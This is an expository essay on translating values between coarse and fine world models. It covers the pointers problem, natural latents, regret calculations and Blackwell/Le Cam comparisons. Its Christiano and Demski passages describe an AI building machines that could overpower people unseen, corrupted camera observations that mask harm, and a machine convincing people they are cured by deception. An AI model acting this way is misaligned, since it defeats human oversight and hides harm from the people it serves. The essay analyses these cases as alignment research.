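Even with a map from old states to new ones, we need a reason for the new states to inherit the old values. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives one in *Rescuing the utility function* (2016), an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics. In his thought experiment, people value warmth in the world for its own sake. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and nobody gets a warm feeling from picturing particles. Some people conclude that heat does not exist, so there is nothing there to value.

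Yudkowsky replies that this conclusion is a value judgement, although it sounds like physics. Discovering what heat consists of does not imply that only the basic ingredients of the universe can matter. His principle is that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X, so a warm summer is still better than a cold winter. This amounts to the pulled-back utility, with a φ that computes temperature from the motion of the particles. The map comes from physics, so there is no need to search for the best fit.

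He does not think consistency requires anyone to accept the principle, since an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that cares about particle motion. He appeals instead to people who are still undecided, and suggests they would find it odd to end up with a utility of zero everywhere.

The default is less obvious when the old concept covers several things. Yudkowsky imagines people who had always valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers as one kind of warmth. The pulled-back utility would still assign both the same value. But people who learned that the two are physically unrelated might decide that they had only ever cared about one.

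Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a similar case, in which a machine's goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The machine defines diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four others. Once it learns about neutrons, it must decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier, counts as carbon. The article compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, once people see minds as made of parts, some of which chimpanzees share. Any translation of values into the finer model implies an answer to such questions, even if nobody has considered them.

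Sometimes the old concept was a mistake. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that the fluid was what made warmth good. Yudkowsky prefers to go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attach those to the motion of particles, rather than value the nearest thing to caloric in modern physics, perhaps electricity. De Blanc's method, by contrast, looks for the nearest structural match and has no access to the agent's reasons for valuing a state. Yudkowsky does not settle how far back to go. He regards it as consistent either to keep people's explicit moral theories wherever they can be carried over without much stretching, or to keep only the intuitions behind them.

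An agent that never translates its utility can also go badly wrong. The diamond article imagines a machine that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When quantum experiments contradict its model, its best remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. Arbital notes that a machine that assigns the same utility to all quantum universes would behave the same way. The article also says nobody has even a candidate formula for moving the goal to the new physics. De Blanc's objective is arguably one, though only for small models with a finite number of states.

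### The pointers problem

De Blanc and Yudkowsky mostly discuss an agent that revises its own world model. The same difficulty arises between a person and a machine, where ARC also looks for a map from one model to the other. John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own world models. A latent variable is something that a model includes but nobody observes directly, such as another person's happiness.

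He bases this view on two facts about values. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, so their values are not about observations or their own estimates. But people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields, so their values are not about the lowest-level description of the world either. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the variables people value, and to say what "corresponds" means.

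A machine that relies on people's estimates can infer their values incorrectly. In Wentworth's example, a machine shows someone pictures of possible worlds, and the person ranks them. One of the worlds contains a genocide in a remote country, which the pictures do not show, so the person ranks it as high as a similar world without one. The person ranks worlds with mass graves in the news low, and the machine infers that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

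Wentworth also imagines paying someone to etch one's name on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If the engraver left the name off, the customer would never find out but would still care. De Blanc's criterion cannot handle this case if the models begin after the launch. "Name on" and "name off" both last forever whatever anyone does, and both give the same sensor readings. A map that swaps the two states therefore gets the same perfect score of 0 as the map that keeps them in place, although the swap reverses the customer's utility. Including the engraver's workshop in both models would give the two maps different scores, because the engraver's actions there lead to one state or the other.

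Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Wentworth's post, considers the question important but close to de Blanc's, and thinks the post neglects that people learn. A learner has a range of hypotheses about the world rather than one fixed model, and needs a utility that applies to all of them. Kosoy starts from a permanent "ontological model", which assigns a reward r to each of its states and only partly specifies how they change. Every hypothesis must refine this model and have a map ι from its own states to the permanent ones, so its reward is by construction the pulled-back utility r∘ι. The agent never faces an ontological crisis because it considers only hypotheses that have such a map, but nothing it learns can lead it to value two states differently if ι sends them to the same permanent state.

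Kosoy proposes that the machine adopt the person's hypotheses and initial probabilities as well as their utility, so that the person has reason to trust its choices. Kosoy argues that the machine could still do better than the person because it can have other senses and means of acting, including access to a computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses.

### Whether a right translation exists

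Wentworth's answer to whether the pointers problem can be solved is "Definitely not always." For example, some people value the happiness of ghosts, but probably nothing in the world corresponds to a ghost. Trees are different because examining one tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state this idea as a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Suppose also that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of either agent's variable. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever that is, if and only if the first agent's variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such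 a variable a natural latent.

The condition is necessary because the second agent might use X₁ or X₂ alone as its variable, and either would account for the connection between them. It is sufficient because anything one can determine from either observation alone is part of what connects them, and the second agent's variable must contain all of that. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because one can estimate it from any moderately large portion of the gas, and distant portions are nearly independent given the temperature.

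The clarity of a water supply is another example, if every glass from the tap is exactly as clear as the supply. Either of two glasses reveals the clarity, and once it is known, one glass gives no further information about how the other looks. Any model that explains both glasses must therefore contain enough to determine clarity. The function that extracts clarity from the model is a coarsening map, and the householder's utility can be pulled back along it. (Lang and Forré study translations that are linear functions of feature strengths.) A model is not guaranteed to determine the name on the plaque, since no observation after the launch reveals it.

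The theorem also covers approximate cases, with errors measured as entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about one variable when the other is known. Like the other value-free measures, entropy can be small when the stakes are large. A yes-or-no variable that the second model gets wrong 1% of the time leaves at most about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, but if each error causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is still 10. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. Where they do, the agents still have to work out which variables in the two models match.

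Abram Demski doubts that the best available translation is the right thing to aim for. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), he separates the mismatch between models from related problems, such as inferring values from behaviour and stopping a machine from manipulating people. His example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists see it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people could only think of it as one thing, and a machine's better model contained only the symptoms and the links between them. The machine would have no "depression" variable to reduce, and it should not just convince people that they are cured.

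There may be no good translation in such a case, and Demski would then want the machine not to act on a poor one. De Blanc's method returns the best map it can find, even if that map is poor. A large remaining divergence would be a warning, but he does not say how large is too large. Demski considers the machine's estimate of depression good enough if the person believes it tracks the truth. A patient can believe this of an excellent psychiatrist, and trust the psychiatrist's judgement over their own. Agreement with the person's current opinion would be the wrong target, because the machine could achieve it by deception.

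The views differ most on Demski's example of a society whose whole morality, including its reasons for honesty and for not killing relatives, rests on keeping ancestral ghosts happy. For Wentworth, the search for something that corresponds to the ghosts fails. Yudkowsky discusses a different case, in which people who believe that "good" means "what God wants" lose their faith. He would have them return to the moral feelings they had before the theory, which suggests that the society should keep valuing honesty and stop trying to please the ghosts. Demski points out that its members might not trust their first reaction to learning that the ghosts don't exist, and might need help to work out what they would endorse on reflection.

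Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ partly because Wentworth asks a factual question about correspondence, while Yudkowsky asks what to value once the facts are known. But they also disagree about how much the facts determine. Where natural latents exist, any two for the same observations determine each other, so a variable has essentially one correct counterpart. Yudkowsky thinks several translations can be equally consistent even when the physics is completely known, and people have to choose between them by asking what they care about.

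## Why values defined in the coarse model can hide what it leaves out

Once someone has carried the householder's utility over to the four fine states, any of the measures can compare the two models of the water supply. But the pulled-back utility gives safe and toxic water the same value, so a test that relies on it may be unable to register that the coarse model leaves toxicity out. The argument has three premises:

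1. The test scores each fine state by the pulled-back utility, U∘φ.
2. The coarse model predicts the coarse states correctly under every available action.
3. The person would care about some merged difference on learning of it, and the available actions affect it.

The first two premises imply that acting on the coarse model has a measured regret of 0. If the third is also true, the person may be losing something that the measured regret leaves out.

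### From the premises to a regret of 0

Premise 2 means that for every fine state s, action a and coarse state s̄′,

Σ_{s′ in s̄′} p(s′ | s, a) = p̄(s̄′ | φ(s), a)

so the causal-abstraction error is 0. Now let v be any function that gives each coarse state a number. Multiplying both sides by v(s̄′) and adding up over the coarse states gives

Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · v(φ(s′)) = Σ_s̄′ p̄(s̄′ | φ(s), a) · v(s̄′)

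With U in place of v, this means that every action earns the same expected reward in both models. With a planner's current guess in place of v, it means that the next Bellman update is the same too. If planning starts from 0 everywhere, the two models agree after every update, and in the limit

v_π(s) = v̄_π(φ(s))

for every policy π that treats merged states alike. The same reasoning applies if each update takes the best action instead of the one that π prescribes. A policy that is best in the coarse model is therefore also best in the fine one, even compared with policies that respond to the finer detail, and its regret is 0.

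The other measures also miss what the coarse model leaves out. Moving probability between merged states adds nothing to the value-weighted error, and matching the whole distribution of total rewards doesn't detect this shift either, because the rewards depend only on the coarse states.

Premise 3 introduces a refined utility, which may differ between merged states. Acting on the coarse model can lead to large regret under that utility. The calculation above gives 0 however large this regret is, because it doesn't use the refined utility.

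This argument is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem. Part of it is well known because, under the first two premises, the grouping is at the highest level of Li and colleagues' hierarchy, where planning in the coarse model is safe.

The nearest published result is about feedback. In Lang and Forré's framework, a person who sees an observation o forms a belief ε(o)(ω) about the strength of each feature ω, and gives the observation the score Σ_ω ε(o)(ω) · R(ω). If R′ adds 0 to every score, one cannot distinguish R from R + R′ using the scores. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining uncertainty about the worth of trajectories consists exactly of the differences these R′ make to that worth.

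For example, suppose the features are clarity and toxicity, and the person never believes that any water is toxic. The scores are then the same whether toxicity is worth −2, 0 or 2. A single observation that made the person believe some water was toxic, such as a warning label, would be enough to distinguish these values. This person at least has an attitude to toxicity that feedback could reveal, whereas the householder has none.

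### A regret of 0 and a regret of 1.9

Suppose that the householder, on learning about toxicity, would give clear-safe a utility of 1, cloudy-safe 0, clear-toxic −1 and cloudy-toxic −2. Clarity is still worth 1, and toxicity costs 2. The refined values of the two treatments are:

- Filter: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- Additive: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.1

The householder's choice of the additive has a regret of 0 under the pulled-back utility, as before, but a regret of 0.8 − (−1.1) = 1.9 under the refined utility.

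If toxicity cost K instead of 2, the refined regret would be K − 0.1 for any K above 0.1, and the measured regret would still be 0. A measured regret of 0 therefore puts no limit on the refined regret. (One could take the worst case over a range of refined utilities, but someone would have to choose the range.)

The measured regret would also be 0 if water with the additive were always safe, and the additive would then be the better choice by the refined utility too.

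### Hidden differences with familiar consequences

Premise 2 is demanding. Toxic water makes people sick, and someone with no concept of toxicity may well have a concept of sickness.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's report, discussed this point earlier in 2021. He imagines an AI that plans to build tiny machines that people have no concept of. In the human model, people still seem to be in control during the early stages of the plan, even though the machines could easily overpower them. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem. He came to think, without much confidence, that it is probably manageable, because an event people cannot understand is a problem only if it has consequences they can understand.

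The water example can include such a consequence. Suppose that toxic water makes people sick one step later with probability 0.9, and safe water with probability 0.1. The coarse model includes sickness, with a utility of −3, and good health, with a utility of 0. It cannot tell the two kinds of water apart, so it predicts sickness with probability 0.18 after either. That is the average one would see if a tenth of all water so far had been toxic. With γ = 0.9, the true values are now:

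- Filter: 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.53
- Additive: 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = −1.53

| How the treatments are valued | Filter | Additive | Regret of choosing the additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse values, clarity only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Refined utility, clarity and toxicity | 0.8 | −1.1 | 1.9 |
| Coarse values with sickness, as the coarse model predicts it | 0.314 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Coarse values with sickness, at its true probability | 0.53 | −1.53 | 2.06 |

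The coarse model still recommends the additive, but premise 2 is now false and the test detects a regret of 2.06. The test uses only values the householder already has, so it needs no utility for toxicity. It does need the true probability of sickness, which can come from the fine model or from experience.

Experience might correct the coarse model without adding toxicity as a variable. If the model's states recorded which treatment the householder had used, it could learn to predict sickness with probability 0.9 after the additive and 0.1 after the filter. The householder would then choose the filter without knowing why the additive makes people sick. This supports Christiano's view that a model can leave out a distinction that matters only through its consequences, as long as it predicts those consequences correctly.

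#### Differences that matter in themselves

A distinction can also matter apart from anything it leads to. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, separates the two kinds of value in a formula. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how good o is in itself. The impact on xᵢ is the expected value from xᵢ if o occurs, minus the expected value from xᵢ if o does not. In De Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid the flu, so all the vaccination's value comes from the second term.

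For toxicity, the impact through sickness is 0.9 × (−3) − 0.1 × (−3) = −2.4, or −2.16 after one step of discounting. Subtracting the additive's 0.1 advantage in clarity from the size of this loss leaves the regret of 2.06. Once the probabilities are known, the householder can calculate this impact from existing values, but those values don't include r(toxic). If toxicity itself also carried a penalty of 2, the additive would be worth −3.53 and its refined regret would be 4.06, but the test would miss about half of that regret.

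De Font-Reaulx thinks that a machine could infer many of a person's values from other values. Because people value their health, we can be confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen the stranger near one. In the same way, a machine with the fine model could work out that the householder would want to avoid toxic water.

Most people would presumably give toxic water a low utility mainly because it makes people sick. If that is the householder's only reason, then the regret of 1.9 in the first calculation arises because the original model stops before anyone gets sick, and the remedy is to extend the model to include sickness.

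Suppose a cook's model treats lobsters as things without feelings, and correctly predicts how they move, cook and taste. If lobsters do feel pain, these predictions could all still be correct. The cook might care a great deal on learning of their pain, but a test based on the cook's present values would find no regret in boiling them alive.

Christiano's reply only partly covers such cases. He assumes that people mainly want to stay safe, think well, and have their AI keep their options open until they have decided what they want. If that works, they eventually learn about the tiny machines and everything else in the AI's model, and can act on what they then value. Similarly, the cook could stop boiling lobsters after learning that they feel pain. But the lobsters already boiled would still have suffered, and the earlier test would still have given a regret of 0.

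### Late consequences and false readings

Consequences that people understand may come too late to affect a test's result. If sickness followed n steps after drinking, the regret of the additive would be 2.4 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.1 as long as this is positive, or 0.74 for a delay of ten steps and 0.19 for a delay of twenty. A test that followed the consequences for only ten steps would miss sickness at step twenty and give a regret of 0. From a delay of 31 steps on, the additive would be the better choice even with perfect forecasts, because the discount factor gives sickness so little weight. A regret of 0 would then be correct by the householder's stated values, though one might doubt that anyone cares so little about being sick later.

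Christiano considers an AI that looks only a few weeks ahead, when people would need decades to discover that they dislike the result. He argues that if the AI is causing the trouble, or can prevent it, it must be reasoning in some way about the long-term effects. People would need a trustworthy version of that reasoning, but they would not need the concept of a tiny machine.

Christiano also considers effects that look like noise. The machines might slightly bias events in people's brains that everyone had assumed were random, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. Each event would look normal, but people could understand and object to the bias in the whole series. Finding it from data alone could take a long time. For example, if a coin's chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the shift is only two standard errors after 10,000 tosses. He hopes that an AI that understands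 the bias could be made to reveal it.

#### Direct and indirect translation

Even an immediate and familiar consequence can escape a test if the translation between the models goes by way of corrupted observations. Christiano compares two ways to translate a state s′ of the AI's model into the human model. The direct map c sends s′ to the human state that describes the same situation, so it acts as a coarsening map. The indirect map first works out what people would observe in s′, and then asks what they would infer from it:

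c*(s′) = P( s | people in s would observe what they observe in s′ )

The two maps agree as long as appearances are accurate. If someone hacks a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room, the direct map gives "the camera is hacked", while the indirect map gives "there is a cat in the room".

Suppose the householder is treating water for a relative who lives far away, and knows the relative's health only from a monitor. The additive also causes a fault that makes the monitor always show good health, and the householder trusts the monitor completely. With the direct map, the additive has a regret of 2.06, as before. With the indirect map, the additive always leads to good health and is worth 0.9, against 0.53 for the filter, so its measured regret is 0. The coarse model has a state for sickness and the householder gives it a low utility, so a test with the right translation would have detected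 the loss.

Lang and Forré recall a similar real case, an early experiment in training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle.

Christiano thinks corrupted observations are the part of the problem that needs solving. He worries that training might favour the indirect map because it may be simpler to specify. Specifying it requires only the two world models, while specifying the direct map also requires the correspondence between them, which could be very complicated. One of his ideas is to require continuity, so that similar situations have similar translations. The indirect map violates this because it translates a perfect fake as real, but a fake with one visible flaw as a fake. However, he did not find a way to impose the requirement,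 because it is hard to define "similar" inside the AI's model without going through the human one.

### If the values really are coarse

One can also reject premise 3. If the householder learned about toxicity and cared about it only as a cause of sickness, then the pulled-back utility would be correct, and so would the measured regret of 0 in the original example. Many of the differences that a coarse model merges do not matter to the agent in themselves, such as which side of the hallway it is walking on.

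A stronger objection is that people cannot value a distinction they lack the concepts to draw. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, hold that what people value, and even what they can value, depends on the concepts they currently use. Taken literally, this means the householder does not yet value avoiding toxicity, so a test based on the householder's current values leaves nothing out.

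De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome differently, as how they would judge it if they encountered it. By that definition, people already value outcomes they have never thought about, so the householder disvalues toxic water without knowing it. The two definitions agree about what the householder would do after learning about toxicity, which is all premise 3 needs. They differ on whether that disposition counts as a present value, and therefore on whether the test failed at its task or was given the wrong one.

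De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the later judgement should count for a smoker who would stop if they knew what smoking does to their health, and so whether an AI should help them smoke. For the water supply, it seems clear that the later judgement should count, since few people would want to be held to a choice of poison that they made in ignorance.

This is harder when people have a reason for leaving a distinction out. An examiner who marks anonymous scripts would probably care if they learned that one was a friend's, but would regard that reaction as a bias and not want it to affect the mark. Premise 3 therefore needs to be about differences that the person would think it right to care about. How the person learns of the difference may also matter, since a skilful persuader could make people care about almost anything.

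#### Why behaviour does not settle it

Inferring the refined utility from what people do may not avoid these questions. If a machine assumes that people know everything in its own model, it mistakes their ignorance for a preference. Suppose a machine with the fine model sees the householder choose the additive and assumes the choice is informed. The additive is the better choice only if 0.9 − K ≥ 0.8, so the machine concludes that K, the utility the householder loses to toxicity, is at most 0.1, when the true figure is 2.

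Rane and colleagues demonstrate this mistake in a grid world where a person walks to one of two goals. Blocks stand in the way, and some have a notch that a person can walk through. People who don't notice the notches treat the whole block as solid. In one scenario, a simulated walker who misses the notches prefers the pink goal but sees a way to it in only one of three grids, and goes to the yellow goal in the other two. A standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour, which assumes that the walker knows about the notches, identified yellow as the preferred goal with high confidence. A method that estimated the walker's model together with the reward correctly identified pink.

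Rane and colleagues also showed the walks to 100 people. In this difficult scenario, 70% correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, and 98% or 99% chose the right goal in the other three scenarios. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on the same approach. In its driving example, a driver who thinks only about the slower car while overtaking it may hit another car in the passing lane.

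These methods can account for a person's ignorance, but they do not provide the missing utility. In Rane and colleagues' grids, the walker has preferences about both goals and misses only a route. If a machine correctly recognises that the householder has no concept of toxicity, it can infer nothing about toxicity from the choice of the additive, so K could have any value.

### Whether people's models already keep what they value

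Premise 3 might hold in principle but rarely in practice. People cannot think about everything, and if they leave out what matters least to them, most lost distinctions should be harmless. The main evidence for this comes from *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021).

They propose that people plan with a simplified version of a task that includes only some of its causes and effects, which they call a construal. The value of a construal c is

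VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) is that plan's value in the real task, and |c| is the number of effects the construal includes. The first term is the best achievable value minus the regret of acting on the simplified model. A good construal therefore keeps regret low without including much detail.

Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes on an 11 × 11 grid, in which participants had to move a dot to a goal. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles whose positions varied from maze to maze. In the model, each step lowered a plan's value by 1, so representing an obstacle was worthwhile only if planning without it would add more than one step. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

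In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes. When the model's probability of including an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, awareness of the obstacle was 0.133 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles disappeared after the first move, so people had to plan in advance. The corresponding increase in awareness was 0.115. The third experiment, with 156 people, used obstacles that affected the choice of route but were far from the best path. Half of these participants had to say which of two positions an obstacle had occupied, and the model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

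Ho and colleagues used two control groups to check whether planning was responsible. One saw the same mazes for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's path. After the researchers accounted for what the controls remembered, the coefficient for the model's effect on accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58, but the one for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039. In another version, people used the mouse to uncover hidden obstacles, and the model predicted which ones they looked at.

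This is good evidence that people tend to keep details that affect their goals, but the householder's omission is of a different kind. Ho and colleagues assume that the construal and the real task have the same states and utility. Participants wanted to reach the goal in few steps, and obstacles mattered only because they caused delay. Participants also knew what obstacles were and could see all of them before planning, except in the version with hidden obstacles.

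The formula, like the test, can miss the importance of toxicity in the water supply. Let C be the penalty for including toxicity in the model. Under the pulled-back utility, the householder gets 0.9 with or without it, so the best construal leaves it out however small C is. Under the refined utility, including it raises the result from −1.1 to 0.8, which is worthwhile if C is below 1.9. If toxicity matters only through sickness, it is worth including if C is below 2.06. People who simplified perfectly according to their present values would therefore keep distinctions whose consequences they already care about, but drop those they would care about only after learning of them.

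#### Later experiments

People don't seem to simplify perfectly, even when the values are clear. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that to know exactly how much value a simplification would lose, a person has to work through the full task, which defeats the purpose of simplifying. They propose that people start with a nearly empty model, imagine moving through the scene, and add an object only when the imagined path runs into it.

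This account fits Ho and colleagues' own data better than the value-guided model does, especially the data on which hidden obstacles people uncovered. For those data, its correlations were 0.88 and 0.95 on two sets of mazes, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the value-guided model. The two fit the memory-test data almost equally well.

Chen and colleagues then designed a test for which the accounts make different predictions. Participants saw a ball above an array of obstacles, predicted which of five buckets it would land in, and later had to recall where the obstacles were. The ball would hit some obstacles without any effect on which bucket it reached. Other obstacles strongly affected the outcome, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better. The correlation with their memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time account and −0.65 for the value-guided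 one. At least in this task, people remembered the obstacles their imagined path touched, whether or not those obstacles affected the outcome.

An object's position can also affect whether people include it in their model. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the maze experiments and ran a new one. They found that people were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of its nearest neighbours. Irrelevant obstacles entered people's models because they were next to relevant ones, and relevant obstacles with irrelevant neighbours tended to be left out. The strength of the effect varied considerably between people. It did little harm here, since participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with almost no detours, but a missing detail could do more harm elsewhere.

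People often choose sensibly when they can decide how finely to observe. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) reports an experiment on causal learning in which 70 participants chose a level of detail at each step. Medium detail was enough for their goals, and they chose it 43% of the time, compared with 38% for fine detail and 19% for coarse. The more often participants used medium detail, the more goals they achieved. But the experimenters provided all three levels, so nobody had to discover that a finer one existed.

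People may also keep a simplification after it has stopped being useful. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, and explains both good and bad plans by people's attempts to avoid the effort of representing details and of switching to a different representation. A householder whose water had always been safe would have had no reason to think about toxicity, and might keep sorting water into clear and cloudy after the additive came into use.

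## When neither model refines the other

The pulled-back utility and the causal-abstraction error both need a coarsening map from one model to the other, which cross-cutting models lack. Suppose the householder still sorts water into clear and cloudy, but the machine sorts it only into safe and toxic.

### An average in place of a map

The obvious substitute is an average. If clear water is worth 1 and cloudy water 0, the machine can give each of its states the expected utility of the water in it:

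U(safe) = P(clear | safe) and U(toxic) = P(clear | toxic)

De Blanc's two-way maps also produce an average when one new state matches several old ones.

In a household that uses only the filter and the additive, these utilities are 0.8 for safe water and 0.9 for toxic water, so the machine would prefer toxic water. A second household has two more treatments. Boiling gives safe water that is clear with probability 0.4, and a cheap additive gives toxic water that is clear with probability 0.15. This household filters half of its safe water and boils the rest. A third of its toxic water comes from the first additive and two thirds from the cheap one. The utilities are now

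- Safe: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6
- Toxic: ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.4

The treatments work the same way in both households, and both householders care only about clarity. Only their habits differ, yet the translation ranks toxic water above safe water in one household and below it in the other. In the second household, the machine would value the filter at 0.6 and the additive at 0.4, so it would choose the filter. The householder values them at 0.8 and 0.9, so this choice has a regret of 0.1. It avoids the toxic water, but for a reason unrelated to toxicity. The averages would also shift if the household changed its habits on the machine's advice.

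An exact translation would avoid the problem. Lang and Forré prove that a machine's features can represent a person's values if a linear function maps them to the person's features and agrees with the person's beliefs about every observation. No such function exists here, because two glasses can be equally toxic but differ in clarity.

The theorem on natural latents doesn't help either, because it requires the machine's variable to explain why two glasses from the same tap look alike, and toxicity does not explain that. Wentworth and Lorell do give reasons to expect many concepts to match in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and researchers have successfully grafted and merged separately trained neural networks. This is some evidence against extreme mismatches, but it doesn't rule out gaps in particular places.

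### Blackwell's order

Another approach is to leave the householder's values aside and compare what each model would allow anyone to do, whatever they wanted. Each model is then a source of information about a set of underlying states, here the four fine states of the water. In each state θ, a source P gives report x with probability P_θ(x). Someone sees the report and chooses an action, and the payoff depends on the action and the state.

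One way to compare sources is by how useful they are for making decisions. P is at least as useful as Q if, in every decision problem, the best plan based on P's reports does at least as well on average as the best plan based on Q's. A decision problem consists of a set of actions, their payoffs and the initial probabilities of the states.

The other way is by imitation. Someone who sees P's report x can draw a fake report y with probability K(y | x). P can imitate Q if some rule K gives the fake reports the same probabilities as Q's real ones in every state:

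Q_θ(y) = Σ_x K(y | x) · P_θ(x)

K cannot depend on θ, because the person drawing the fake report does not know the state. In effect, K adds noise to P's reports.

The two comparisons always agree. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved that a source that can imitate another is at least as useful, but proved the converse only for two underlying states. Other statisticians then extended the result to sources with finitely many possible reports, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

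Imitation implies usefulness because anyone who can use P to imitate Q's reports can follow the plan they would have used with Q and get the same average payoff in every state. For the converse, consider the set of all sources that P can imitate. This set is convex because a mixture of two imitation rules is another imitation rule. If Q lies outside the set, a flat surface separates Q from it. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) shows how to turn the coefficients of that surface into the payoffs of a decision problem in which Q does strictly better than P.

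Refinement is a special case of imitation. Suppose that the state fully determines each source's report, as it does for clarity and toxicity. If P gives the same report in two states, any fake report based on it has the same probabilities in both. P can therefore imitate Q only if Q also gives the same report in both, which means that P refines Q. Conversely, if P refines Q, the coarsening map from P's reports to Q's is an imitation rule with no randomness.

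Full information about the four states is thus at least as useful as clarity for every purpose. Neither clarity nor toxicity can be simulated from the other, so Blackwell's order does not rank them. Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* that most pairs of sources are incomparable in this way.

### Le Cam's deficiency

Lucien Le Cam dealt with incomparable sources in 1964 by measuring how badly the best imitation fails. Write KP_θ for the distribution of fake reports in state θ. The deficiency of P with respect to Q is

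δ(P, Q) = min over K of max over θ of TV( KP_θ, Q_θ )

P is the source that does the imitating. The definition uses the total variation distance in the state where the imitation is worst, and then chooses the rule that makes this distance as small as possible. (In general the minimum is an infimum.)

For any loss function with values between 0 and 1, and any rule for acting on Q's reports, there is a rule for acting on P's reports whose expected loss is at most δ(P, Q) higher in every state (Mariucci 2016, *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*). No smaller number would give this guarantee for all such losses. Wang states the result in terms of value, with δ(P, Q) as the largest amount by which Q can outperform P in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the payoffs span a range of B, the limit is B times as large.

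#### The four water states

Someone with full information can imitate clarity perfectly by leaving out the toxicity, so the deficiency in that direction is 0.

In the other direction, someone who sees only that the water is clear has to imitate a report of the exact state. Suppose they answer "clear-safe" with probability a and "clear-toxic" with probability 1 − a. If the water is clear-safe, the real report is always "clear-safe", so the distance is 1 − a. If it is clear-toxic, the distance is a. The larger of these distances is smallest at a = 1/2, and the same holds for cloudy water, so the deficiency is 1/2.

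To imitate toxicity using clarity, one answers "safe" with probability a on seeing clear water, and the distances are again 1 − a and a. By symmetry, using toxicity to imitate clarity works equally badly.

| First source | Second source | First imitates second | Second imitates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Clarity | 0 | 1/2 |
| Full information | Toxicity | 0 | 1/2 |
| Clarity | Toxicity | 1/2 | 1/2 |
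| Toxicity | A test strip for toxicity that is right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.1 |

The two numbers measure how far each model is from refining the other. If one number is 0, one source contains everything in the other, and if both are 0, the sources are equivalent. If neither is 0, each source contains something the other lacks. The shortfall can still be small. In the last row, taking the strip at face value gives an error of 0.1 in every state, and no other rule does better.

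A bet shows where the 1/2 comes from. Suppose half of clear water and half of cloudy water is toxic, and correctly guessing whether a sample is toxic pays 1. Someone who knows the toxicity always wins, while someone who knows only the clarity wins half the time.

These calculations don't use the householder's utility. A model that omitted toxicity had a regret of 0 under the pulled-back utility, but its deficiency is 1/2. Deficiency reflects the omission because the worst case includes people who care about toxicity.

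### The price of covering every purpose

The worst case also includes decision problems that few people have. Imitating a gauge that shows exact litres with the tank gauge that shows only 25-litre bands requires guessing among 25 values, so the deficiency is 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. That is almost twice the deficiency for leaving out toxicity, although few owners would mind being wrong by one litre. The figure is high because it comes from decision problems that reward only naming the exact litre.

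Statisticians have long known about this weakness. Torgersen's *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection* repeats Erich Lehmann's warning that decision problems of no interest in a given situation can affect the overall comparison. One remedy is to narrow the family of utilities. But *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) proves that, for people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, no order weaker than Blackwell's has matching descriptions in terms of value and information.

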